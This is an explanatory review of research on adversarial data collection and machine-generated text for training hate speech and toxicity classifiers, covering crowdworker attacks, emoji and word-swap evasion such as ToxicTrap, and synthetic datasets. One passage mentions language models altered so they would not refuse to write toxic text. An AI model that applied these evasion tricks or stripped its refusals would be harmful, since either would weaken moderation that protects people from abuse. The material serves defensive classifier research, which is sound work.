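In dynamic adversarial data collection, writers try to fool a classifier, the classifier is retrained on their examples, and the process repeats. Retraining should make old tricks stop working, so the writers have to find new ones, and over many rounds the data should cover more of the classifier's weaknesses.

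### Build it, break it, fix it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tried to improve a detector of offensive messages by having people fool it. The original detector was a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers wrote messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger but that they hoped the classifier would mark as safe. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 offensive messages.

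Fooling the classifier became much harder. The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Attackers also used less profanity. Crowdworkers who had no classifier to fool wrote 3,000 offensive messages for comparison, and 18.2% of these contained profanity. In the adversarial rounds, the share was 2.6% at first and 1.2% by the end. The attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and remarks that are offensive only to a reader with some general knowledge.

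The team then trained one classifier on the adversarial messages and another on the ordinary ones. For both, they added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one and kept the Wikipedia comments in the training data. The table gives F1 for the offensive class as a percentage.

| Test texts | Original classifier | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
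| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Messages written with no classifier to fool | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The original classifier's score is zero by design, because every offensive message in that test had already fooled it. Adversarial training clearly helped against this kind of attack, and training on the same number of ordinary messages was much less effective.

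On Wikipedia comments, however, adversarial training made the classifier worse. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments in the test, the original classifier caught 815 and wrongly flagged about 140 harmless ones, while the new one caught 861 and wrongly flagged about 345. If the error rates stayed the same on a site where 1% of comments were offensive, adversarial training would lower precision from roughly 35% to roughly 20%. This is probably because the crowdworkers wrote only offensive messages. Many of these had innocent wording, but the new harmless examples were all casual chat, which gave the classifier little help in telling such messages from harmless ones.

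The final classifier was also vulnerable to a kind of attack absent from its training data. Crowdworkers' average score rose from 1.6 when they wrote standalone messages to 2.89 when they could reply to a conversation. Encouragement, for example, is harmless in most conversations, but not when the other person has just asked whether to hurt themselves. After training on 2,400 of these replies, a classifier given the whole conversation had an F1 of 66.4 on a separate test set of such replies, compared with 59.0 for one given only the reply.

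### Four rounds and 41,255 entries

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, asked for difficult harmless texts as well as hateful ones. They recruited and trained 20 annotators, a small group because the work was distressing and needed close supervision. The starting classifier was a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT, trained on 11 public datasets with 468,928 texts in total. The annotators then worked through four rounds:

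- In round 1 (11,157 entries), they wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier.
- In round 2 (9,996 entries), the team gave them a list of 22 types of text, hateful and harmless, that earlier research had found difficult for classifiers.
- In round 3 (9,950 entries), they based their texts on real hateful posts, with at least one substantial change to each.
- In round 4 (10,152 entries), each annotator also concentrated on one target group and looked through relevant forums for subtle hate and for neutral discussion of the group.

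The final dataset has 41,255 entries, of which 54% are hateful. From round 2 on, half of the entries were minimal edits, in which an annotator changed an existing text as little as possible to reverse its label. Examples include replacing a minority group with the local council, adding a negation, or quoting the sentence to criticise it.

Training on a hateful and a harmless version of the same sentence stops the classifier from relying on the words they share. A simple classifier adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a score *p*. Each training step raises the weights of the words in a hateful text in proportion to 1 − *p*, and lowers those in a harmless text in proportion to *p*. If both versions score 0.5, the changes to the shared words cancel out, and only the weights of the differing words change. A minority's name that appears in both versions therefore gains no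 weight as evidence of hate. A neural network is more complicated, but the pairs have a similar effect on it.

In round 1, a second annotator checked every entry. In later rounds, other annotators checked every minimal edit and the original texts that had fooled the classifier. Experts settled the doubtful cases. Agreement between annotators fell as the texts became subtler. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.815 for the original texts of round 2 and 0.52 for those of round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. People therefore disagree about some of the hardest examples, and no classifier can match everyone's judgement of them.

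The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 27.7% in round 4. This probably understates the improvement, because the annotators also became more skilled. On the round 4 test set, macro F1 (the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones) rose from 60.9 for the starting classifier to 76.0 for the one trained on the first three rounds. A model trained only on the roughly 8,000 texts from round 2 scored 74.9. The starting classifier had nearly 60 times as many examples from public datasets, so the content of the training examples mattered far more than their number on this kind of text.

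### What the HateCheck result means

Vidgen and colleagues also ran their classifiers on HateCheck, the suite of 29 functional tests. HateCheck's developers chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who worked for NGOs. The suite has 3,728 short test cases, 69% of them hateful, so a program that flagged everything would get 69% right. The starting classifier got 60% right. The final classifier got 95% right and did almost equally well on hateful and harmless cases. The best model in the original HateCheck study, Perspective, got 77% right, with 90% on the hateful cases and 48% on the harmless ones.

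This result is less independent than it looks, because the list of weak points for round 2 came from much the same literature as HateCheck, so the annotators were practising on similar problems. The team found no exact copies of HateCheck cases in their data, but 21 entries matched when they ignored capitals and punctuation. Those entries are a tiny share of the data and matter less than the similarity of the problems. HateCheck cases are also short and simple. Although a low score proves that a classifier has a fault, a classifier with a high score may still have faults that the suite doesn't test for.

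Progress was also uneven. The data from round 1 was 65% hateful and contained no minimal edits. The classifier retrained after that round got 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the classifier it replaced. The final version no longer had this gap and got 93% of the harmless cases right. A developer who stopped after one round could have ended up removing more harmless speech.

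Because the team of annotators was small, the classifier also partly learned the habits of particular writers. In round 2, it scored well on texts by annotators whose other work was in its training data, but its scores dropped substantially when the researchers held out some annotators' texts altogether. Some annotators had also reused one sentence pattern with the name of the group changed, and the researchers banned this. For all the results above, about half of each test set came from annotators absent from the training data.

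### Emoji: large gains from 2,000 examples

*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) started with a classifier trained on all four of these rounds. Ten annotators tried to fool it with emoji, for instance by replacing a violent verb or the name of a group with a picture. More than 60% of the first entries fooled it, a higher rate than against the earlier project's initial classifier, so training on written attacks had done little to prepare it for emoji.

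Three weekly rounds produced 5,912 entries, half of them minimal edits. On test entries with emoji, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after the first round, which supplied only about 2,000 examples. It was 0.76 after the third, so the later rounds brought no measurable improvement. On text without emoji, F1 fell only from 0.85 to 0.84, but that test used adversarial texts from the earlier project rather than ordinary posts.

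The team also wrote a separate suite of 3,930 short test cases, on which accuracy rose from 78% to 88% after one round. The largest gain was on hateful statements in which emoji replaced two key parts, such as the group and the verb. The starting classifier caught 3% of these, and the retrained versions caught between 70% and 79%. But the classifiers from the first two rounds still correctly passed only 45% and 43% of neutral sentences with no emoji, such as one saying that a new manager is gay.

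### A German dataset and the value of mixing methods

Free writing is slow, and annotators run out of ideas. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, therefore tried a different source of examples in each of four rounds. The result was GAHD, a set of 10,996 German texts:

1. Annotators wrote freely, as in the earlier projects.
2. The team translated the English texts of Vidgen and colleagues by machine and ran the German classifier on them. Annotators checked the ones it got wrong.
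3. The team ran the classifier on a million sentences from newspapers, which rarely print hate speech, so nearly everything it flagged was a false alarm. Annotators checked 3,227 of the flagged sentences, and fewer than 50 turned out to be hateful.
4. Annotators made minimal edits to texts that the classifier found difficult.

Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 on GAHD's test set from 0.62 to 0.82 and produced a similar gain on the German version of HateCheck. To compare the methods fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues also added 800 examples at a time to the original training data. The table shows accuracy on German HateCheck as a whole and on two of its tests.

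| Source of the 800 examples | All tests | Neutral statements that name a minority | Implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original training data) | 76.8% | 35.7% | 74.5% |
| Free writing | 79.6% | 82.1% | 71.1% |
| Translations | 78.0% | 4.3% | 97.9% |
| Newspaper sentences | 74.7% | 80.7% | 43.5% |
| Minimal edits and related texts | 78.1% | 93.6% | 44.2% |
| A mixture of all four | 86.6% | 90.7% | 77.9% |

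About three quarters of the translated texts were hateful. Adding them made the classifier catch nearly all implicit hate but also flag almost every neutral mention of a minority. The newspaper sentences were nearly all harmless and had the opposite effect. Each source alone mostly traded one kind of error for the other, much as moving the threshold does, and only the mixture reduced both. Adversarial examples can therefore improve how a classifier ranks texts, but a one-sided set may only make it flag more or fewer of them.

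### Can a program stand in for the attackers?

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tried to make better use of a fixed number of human attacks. They fine-tuned T5, a language model, on the round 2 texts from Vidgen and colleagues. In the simpler method, direct imitation, the model received the first half of a text and its label, and learned to write the second half. In the other method, a small classifier also steered the wording towards the intended label, whereas ALICE steers towards the wrong verdict.

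The team trained a BERT classifier on the human-written texts from rounds 1 and 2 plus the imitations. For comparison, they used TextFooler, a program that replaces influential words with near-synonyms. The table gives AUC on each round's human-written texts. None of the classifiers' training data came from rounds 3 and 4.

| Training data | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts only | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
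| With TextFooler's word swaps | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| With direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| With steered imitation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Both kinds of imitation helped with attacks from the round they copied. Only the steered version helped with later rounds, and its gain of 0.02 was about the size of the standard error over three runs. The evidence that imitation prepares a hate speech classifier for new human attacks is therefore weak. The evidence is stronger for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy on the next round of human attacks rose from 32.5% to 43.4%.

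The word swaps did not help at all with later rounds, but they can still protect a classifier against attacks that consist of word swaps. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) built an attack called ToxicTrap, which first measures how much the classifier's score depends on each word of a toxic text. Starting with the most influential word, it tries synonyms, misspellings and look-alike characters until the classifier labels the text harmless. Against a BERT classifier for tweets, 72% of attacks succeeded. After the team added altered tweets to the training data, 11% did, and F1 on unaltered tweets stayed at about 0.73.

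The researchers also trained a version of the classifier on five other automatic attacks. ToxicTrap then succeeded only 6% of the time, although this version had never trained on it. The training also lowered F1 from 0.73 to 0.69 and recall on unaltered tweets from 0.71 to 0.64. These success rates are flawed because they count every changed verdict as a successful attack. Some variants of ToxicTrap replaced an insult with a neutral word, and a text without its insult may really be harmless.

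### Does the training help on ordinary text?

People trying to fool a classifier write unusual texts, so a classifier trained on those texts may get better at classifying unusual texts and worse at everything else. The extra false alarms on Wikipedia comments are consistent with this objection. The most careful test comes from question answering, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a short passage.

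In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions. All three groups saw the same passages, so any difference in the questions came from the attempt to fool a model. The team then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on adversarial tests than those trained on ordinary questions, but worse on a collection of 12 other datasets. For BERT, ordinary questions were significantly better on nine of the 12, six of them by more than ten percentage points.

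Keeping only the successful attacks lowered accuracy further. On SQuAD, a standard dataset, BERT gave exactly the right answer 42.6% of the time after training on questions that had fooled it. The figure was 51.9% after training on a random sample of everything the attackers wrote, including failed attempts, and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions. Dinan and colleagues kept only messages that fooled the classifier. Vidgen and colleagues also kept failed attempts, which made up nearly three quarters of the entries in their last round and may have made their data more useful.

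The harm may also depend on the number of rounds. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of a task that involves judging whether a statement follows from a paragraph. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 statements with no model, 550 with a model that never changed, and 550 with a model that the team retrained after every round. Researchers wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements without using a model, so that the test's design would not favour adversarial data.

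For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. Its advantage then disappeared, and after 20 rounds the model trained on data from the full loop made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Data collected against the unchanging model gave results in between. The adversarial statements were also more varied in vocabulary and grammar. This is good evidence that a long loop can help on text that nobody wrote to fool a model. But all the training and test statements were about the same ten paragraphs. Hate speech isn't limited to a fixed set of passages, so 20 rounds might cover much less of it.

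The hate speech projects ran for three or four rounds, and their results on ordinary text are mixed. GAHD slightly lowered scores on existing datasets of German posts and comments. Vidgen and colleagues measured progress on their own rounds and on HateCheck, neither of which resembles a random sample of posts. The public models in the HateDay study did far worse on random tweets than on short test cases, so the 95% on HateCheck is weak evidence of how many false alarms the same classifier would raise on a real platform.

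### Does it help a different model?

Adversarial data seems to help models similar to the one people attacked, which matters because developers replace their models often. In the question-answering study, RoBERTa models trained on questions that had fooled BERT beat RoBERTa models trained on ordinary questions by six to nine percentage points on older adversarial tests. However, ELECTRA gained nothing on those tests from questions written to fool ELECTRA itself.

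The emoji project offers some evidence about hate speech classifiers. Its starting classifier was a DeBERTa model trained on texts written to fool a different model, RoBERTa. It still reached an F1 of 0.85 on test texts from the same rounds. Kirk and colleagues did not train a DeBERTa model without the adversarial texts, so it is unclear how much those texts contributed to the score.

Texts collected to fool one small German classifier were also difficult for commercial systems. On GAHD's test set, Perspective had a macro F1 of 0.61 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.70. A much stronger model may need less adversarial training. GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, scored 0.81 with only instructions and 0.83 with five examples in its prompt. The small classifier needed thousands of adversarial examples to reach 0.82, though it is far cheaper to run on every post.

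## Does machine-written toxic text improve hate speech detection?

People who try to fool a classifier produce useful training examples, but slowly. A language model can write 100,000 texts in a few hours. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether classifiers learn as much from generated text, and their conclusions conflict, largely because they compared it with different things.

Adding generated text to a training set can help a classifier in three ways. The classifier trains for longer, because each pass through the data contains more examples. Hateful text usually makes up a larger share of those examples, because collected datasets contain little of it and developers tend to generate equal amounts of hateful and harmless text. The generated text may also contain wording that the real examples lack. Only this last benefit requires a generator, since repeating the real hateful examples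 provides the other two with almost no extra work. A study that compares adding generated text with adding nothing can therefore show that the classifier improved, but not that the improvement required a language model.

### Large gains over an unchanged classifier

The best-known positive result has this weakness. Hartvigsen and colleagues took two existing classifiers, HateBERT and one based on RoBERTa, and fine-tuned them on ToxiGen, their dataset of statements written by GPT-3. They tested both on three sets of human-written text and on ToxiGen's own test set. The table gives AUC.

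| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (social media posts) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Vidgen and colleagues' adversarial texts | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both classifiers improved on every test set. The human-written texts came from other researchers' projects, so this is evidence that the improvement carries over to new sources. But HateBERT became nearly perfect on machine-written text while remaining mediocre on human-written text, where it still ranked a random toxic example below a random harmless one about a third of the time. Much of what it learned was apparently specific to GPT-3's writing. The starting scores were also close to chance, so almost any relevant training data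 might have raised them. Hartvigsen and colleagues did not compare the machine-written data with repeated real examples or an equal number of additional human-written ones.

ToxiGen compared its two ways of generating text, using equal numbers of statements from each. HateBERT trained on text from ALICE, which steers each word to mislead a classifier, had AUCs of 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54 on the three human-written sets. With text from ordinary sampling, it had AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.59. Steering brought HateBERT no clear benefit on human text, although the RoBERTa classifier did slightly better with it. Combining the two sources worked best, but the combined set was twice as large.

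The training worked even though readers would not call roughly two in five of ToxiGen's "toxic" statements toxic. To see how it could, take 1,000 statements, half with each label, and suppose that 58% of the toxic labels and 90% of the harmless ones are right, as in the team's random sample of ordinary output. The set then contains 340 toxic statements, of which 290 (85%) have the toxic label, and 660 harmless ones, of which 210 (32%) have it. A classifier that learns these proportions will score toxic statements around 0.85 and harmless ones around 0.32. AUC can rise because it measures only whether toxic statements score higher than harmless ones. It doesn't measure whether the scores themselves are accurate, and here the harmless statements score much too high, which could cause false alarms on a site with a low threshold. Real labelling errors are also less random than this, and a classifier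 can learn a consistent error as if it were a rule.

In a newer project, *PersonaHate* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues took more care over labels. They had eight language models write about 34 groups in the voices of 2,285 fictional speakers. GPT-4o had inferred just over half of the speakers from hateful posts on the forum 4chan, and the rest came from a general collection. Several judges then labelled each text, and the team selected 67,000 of the 791,000 texts so that every group had similar coverage. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on this set raised its average F1 on four outside benchmarks from 70.7% to 78.4%. The fine-tuned model beat Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model built from the same Llama model, on three of the four.

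That comparison also used a model with no training for the task. The RoBERTa classifier from Vidgen and colleagues' project provides a better test because it had already been trained on tens of thousands of adversarial examples written by people. Training it on PersonaHate raised its average F1 on the four benchmarks from 75.2% to 78.1%. The gain is smaller, but it suggests that generated text can still improve a classifier that has good human-written training data. One of the four benchmarks consists of machine-written text, which may favour a classifier trained on more text of that kind.

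### Generated text against other people's datasets

Wullach and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in 2021. They started with five datasets of 6,000 to 53,000 real texts and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each one to write up to 240,000 more, half hateful and half harmless. For comparison, they instead added all the real texts from the other four datasets. The table shows the average relative change in F1 for the hateful class.

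| Classifier | Real texts from other datasets (mostly about 80,000) | 10,000 generated | 80,000 generated | 240,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +7.0% | +8.1% | +11.3% | +10.1% |
| RoBERTa | +5.2% | +7.0% | +11.4% | +13.2% |
| ALBERT | −0.7% | +1.1% | +2.8% | +3.1% |

On average, 10,000 generated texts improved detection more than about 80,000 real ones from other datasets. A likely reason is that the generators imitated the dataset that also supplied the test texts, whereas the real posts came from datasets with different topics and definitions of hate.

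Most of the improvement came from recall, and the change in class balance may account for some of it. The largest dataset was 11% hateful, and adding 240,000 balanced texts to its training portion raised the hateful share of the training examples to about 44%. A classifier trained on such a mixture gives higher hate scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. But a lower threshold normally reduces precision, and here precision hardly changed on average. With BERT on the largest dataset, it rose from 73% to 89% while recall fell by about one point. The generated text therefore seems to have improved how the classifiers rank texts. Repeating the original hateful examples might have done so too, but Wullach and colleagues did not test that.

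They also trained classifiers on four datasets and tested them on the fifth, which is closer to using a classifier on a new site. Generated text raised average F1 by 10.5% for BERT, 6.7% for RoBERTa and 31.7% for ALBERT. Most of ALBERT's gain came from one dataset, on which its F1 rose from 29 to 62. On one dataset of tweets, BERT got slightly worse. The baseline results for that dataset also match, to the last decimal, those from the experiment in which training and test texts shared a source, so the table probably contains a copying error.

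### Repeating the real examples often works as well

In *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2023) compared adding machine-written text with repeating real examples. They took 500 or 2,000 real examples from each of four English datasets and added 2,000 texts generated by a fine-tuned GPT-2. They tried four ways of specifying which label each generated text should have. In the other condition, they added 2,000 repeats of the real examples. They ran each experiment ten times and tested every classifier on all four datasets.

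RoBERTa trained on 500 real examples from a dataset of tweets about politics and Covid-19 had a macro F1 of 0.655. The best generation method raised this to 0.716, and repetition raised it to 0.725. Across the 16 combinations of training and test source, repetition beat the best of the four generation methods in ten, tied in one and lost in five. Picking the best of four methods after seeing the results favours generation, so a fair comparison would probably be slightly worse for generation.

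Training time may explain much of this. The classifiers made three passes through the data in batches of 32. With 500 examples, a fifth of them held back for validation, training adjusted the network's weights only about 40 times. Adding 2,000 texts of any kind raises that to 225. The classifier trained without added texts had probably not finished learning from the original examples.

With 2,000 real examples, the advantage almost disappeared. On the same tweets, macro F1 was 0.770 with nothing added, 0.773 with the best generation method and 0.761 with repetition. Casula and Tonelli concluded that the method was unreliable and advised against using it.

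They also found a harmful side effect. In the text generated from one dataset, a common swearword rose from the 10,203rd most informative word for the offensive class to the 4th, which could be useful. But in several of the generated sets, words such as "gay", "woman" and "jews" also became stronger signs of offensiveness. On HateCheck, the suite of short test cases, classifiers that had started with 500 examples got better at catching hate that contained slurs, but they wrongly flagged more harmless uses of the same words. Repetition also increased these false flags, so the generator was not the only cause.

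### When most of the generated hate fails the filter

A larger generator did not solve these problems. In *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) used Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, to repeat Wullach and colleagues' method on six datasets. They generated at least 40,000 texts per label and kept only those that a classifier trained on the real data assigned to the intended label with at least 70% confidence. For most datasets, nearly all the harmless texts passed this filter, but often few of the toxic ones did. The table compares the best macro F1 that any of their classifiers reached with and without the generated texts that passed.

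| Dataset | Toxic texts generated | Toxic texts kept | Best score, real data only | Best score with generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (tweets) | 42,540 | 1,521 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Founta (tweets) | 41,269 | 5,268 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| HatEval (tweets) | 41,273 | 22,587 | 49.0 | 46.9 |
| Stormfront (forum posts) | 40,259 | 22,988 | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| GermEval (German toxic comments) | 40,935 | 5,154 | 81.3 | 76.0 |
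| Patronising language | 44,642 | 10,474 | 71.8 | 73.7 |

The filter removed 96% of the toxic texts generated for the Davidson dataset. Generated text lowered the best score on all four English hate speech datasets and on the German one, and raised it only for patronising language. That gain came from adding only the generated toxic texts, to balance the two classes.

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz attribute the uneven results to a harm filter in Curie, which they say blocked new hateful text but let condescension through. Their figures only partly support this. The Stormfront dataset kept the largest share of its toxic texts, yet detection did not improve. Detection of patronising language did improve, although more than three quarters of the toxic texts for that dataset were lost. Hartvigsen and colleagues had also obtained plenty of implicit hate from GPT-3. Class imbalance is another possible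 cause. The surviving text for the Davidson dataset had 41,790 harmless examples and 1,521 toxic ones, so adding all of it mainly taught the classifier what harmless text looks like.

The experiments also had faults. Spanish text got into the English HatEval data used to fine-tune the generator, and 75 of the 609 German test cases overlapped with the training data. Some classifiers gave every text the same label, including one trained only on real Stormfront posts, so training was unstable even without generated text. Each score in the table comes from a single split of the data, and nobody tested whether the differences were statistically significant. The study is good evidence that most of a generator's output can be unusable, but weaker evidence that training on the rest makes classifiers worse.

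### Simple word edits against 24 ways of generating

Casula and Tonelli returned to the question with newer models and a stronger rival method. For *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), they used a collection of 35,243 posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, in which annotators had marked both hate speech and the groups mentioned. They picked 1,000 posts at random to represent a small dataset and tried to expand it to 31,000 in several ways:

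- Repetition copied the 1,000 posts until there were 31,000.
- Word edits made 30,000 altered copies by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random.
- Generation used six open language models, among them Llama 3.1 8B. The team either fine-tuned each one on the real posts or showed it three examples, and either named a target group or did not, which gave 24 combinations.

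For each combination, they generated 100,000 texts and kept up to 15,000 per label, using only texts whose label matched the prediction of a classifier trained on the 1,000 real posts. They then trained a DeBERTa classifier on each expanded set and tested it on other posts from the collection. Results are averages over five random selections of the starting posts.

Without added data, F1 for the hateful class was 0.652. Word edits raised it to 0.714, higher than any of the 24 generated sets. The best of those, from the instruction-trained version of Llama, reached 0.709. That difference is well within the variation between runs, and another Llama set slightly beat word edits on macro F1, 0.801 to 0.799. So the best language model roughly equalled a method that needs only a dictionary of synonyms and a random number generator, and most of the others did worse.

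Casula and Tonelli suggest that small changes to existing posts make a classifier robust, while generated text adds noise. The source of the labels could also matter. A person labelled each original post, and the label usually still fits after a few words change, but a generator writes a new sentence, and only another model checks whether it is hateful.

Realism seems to matter surprisingly little. Two annotators with a background in linguistics read 1,120 of the filtered texts and judged none of the sample from one T5 setting to be realistic. Yet a classifier trained on that setting's text had an F1 of 0.700, among the better results. A classifier trained on another set, with only about 500 hateful texts, still reached 0.683. If nonsense helps almost as much as fluent hate, the classifier is probably learning something other than how people express hatred. Longer training and less reliance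 on exact wording are both plausible explanations for the improvement. Nonsense did not always help, though. With one set of unrealistic text from OPT, another of the models, F1 was 0.652.

In an earlier version of the same study, *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, mixing word edits and generated text in equal parts gave an F1 of up to 0.722, compared with 0.714 for word edits alone. The improvement passed the looser of the study's two thresholds for statistical significance. However, only six of the 16 mixtures beat word edits alone, and a developer would not know in advance which ones. The methods could complement each other if edits teach a classifier to ignore small changes and generated text adds vocabulary.

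### Which groups benefit?

A classifier can score well on average but protect some groups much better than others. One argument for generated text is that developers can produce more of it about neglected groups. In the 2025 study, the team requested equal numbers of texts about each of seven categories whenever the prompts named a group. The table gives F1 for the hateful class by the category each post is about. The last column shows results for the generated set with the best overall score, whose prompts did not name a group.

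| Category | Nothing added | Repetition | Word edits | Best language model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.679 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.564 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.797 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.575 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.591 |
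| All posts | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.709 |

Every category improved with every method. Religion and origin, which started lowest, gained a good deal, but the gap between the best and worst categories only narrowed from 27 points to 22 with word edits and 23 with the language model. Language models beat word edits only on age, where the best of them reached 0.620, but scores for age varied by six to eight points between runs.

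Repetition raised the score in all seven categories, by as much as nine points, but barely changed the overall score for all posts. These results are hard to reconcile, since nearly every post in the collection belongs to at least one category. The full table also lists the same seven category scores for two different generators, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. If the overall score for repetition is wrong too, repetition did better against machine-written text than it appears.

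More examples about a group do not guarantee better detection. Posts about disability were scarce in the collection, yet the classifier handled them better than posts about gender, which were plentiful. Casula and Tonelli suggest that a category's breadth also matters. "Religion" covers many faiths, each of which attracts different insults, and "origin" covers every country. The models also often failed to write about the requested group. Among the settings with usable text, 36% to 72% of the sampled texts were about the right category, so requesting the same number of texts for each group did not produce a balanced set.

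On HateCheck, naming the group in the prompt tended to help. With one version of Llama, it raised F1 on statements about Muslims from 0.285 to 0.419. Word edits did better still for all seven groups, with scores from 0.400 for women to 0.643 for Black people. These results are poor, since flagging every case in the suite would give an F1 of about 0.82. If a classifier flags too few cases, a method can look good on this measure simply by making it flag more.

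F1 is also an awkward measure of fairness, because it depends on how much of the text about a group is hateful. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whatever the group. Its F1 will be 0.76 for a group if 40% of the posts about it are hateful, but 0.62 if only 15% are. To judge whether generated text makes moderation fairer, a developer needs recall and the false positive rate for each group. The false positive rate is especially important because, in the 2023 experiments, generated text could strengthen the link between a group's name and the offensive label.

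Current systems still detect hate against some groups much better than others. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on machine-written text about 34 groups and found F1 scores from 92.8% for hate aimed at Christians to 63.5% for hate aimed at straight people. Scores for hate aimed at men, Native Americans and Asian people were also below the model's average. In their experiments, training on all 34 groups together worked better for the groups with low scores than training on one group at a time. Classifiers apparently learn much of what they need to detect hostility towards one group from examples about others.

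### ToxiGAN's lead over simple methods

The most favourable result against strong rivals comes from ToxiGAN, in which small networks write the toxic text and a language model supplies only neutral text. Li and colleagues kept half the training data from each of four datasets and replaced the other half with text from one of a dozen sources. In one condition, they also restored the missing real examples, which shows how much a developer could gain by collecting more data. The table gives F1 for the hate classes as a percentage, averaged over the four datasets and five runs.

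| What replaced the missing half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Repeated real examples | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Word edits | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| Translation into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral 7B, shown five examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The real examples | 46.4 | 48.8 |

On average, ToxiGAN did better than every other kind of artificial text and about as well as real data. The differences were small, though. ToxiGAN beat back-translation by a little over one point, and even doubling the real data added less than two and a half. The published averages don't include the variation between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. On a dataset of racist and sexist tweets, back-translation with BERT scored 73.4, compared with 72.2 for ToxiGAN.

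ToxiGAN's advantage was clearest on gaming chats labelled by the form of abuse, such as stereotypes or irony, and on Reddit comments labelled by whether they start a hateful exchange or respond to one. In both, a single offensive word is little help in choosing the right class. ToxiGAN's lead over repetition was largest when only a quarter of the real data remained.

Adding text from prompted language models sometimes made detection worse. With text from GPT-4.1 nano, BERT's score on a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts fell from 34.6 to 26.0. Li and colleagues suspect that the models' output was too polite, which would mean that harmless sentences were labeled hateful. Text from Mistral, which is less restricted, worked better when the prompt included real examples than when it gave only a definition.

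### Is a narrow vocabulary to blame?

Another explanation for disappointing results is that language models repeat themselves. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) argue for it in *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, the study that counted 390 different insults in toxic text written by people. They trained BART, a smaller model, to turn toxic sentences into neutral ones, using pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one neutral. They had current language models, altered so that they would not refuse, write the toxic half of each pair from a neutral sentence or a negative review.

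The joint score for this task combines politeness, fluency and how well the rewritten sentence keeps its meaning. BART scored 0.481 after training on human-written pairs. It scored between 0.428 and 0.459 after training on machine-written toxic versions of neutral sentences, and between 0.322 and 0.362 after training on machine-written toxic versions of reviews. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the smaller range of insults used by the models that wrote the toxic text.

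Their own counts give this explanation little support. One set that Qwen3 32B wrote from reviews contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the human set, but BART scored only 0.338 with it. A set that the largest Llama model wrote from neutral sentences contained 293, the fewest of all, and BART scored 0.451 with it. Across the ten synthetic sets, those with more different insults tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.6), mainly because the review sets had larger vocabularies and worse results. Among sets from the same source, there was no sign that a wider vocabulary helped.

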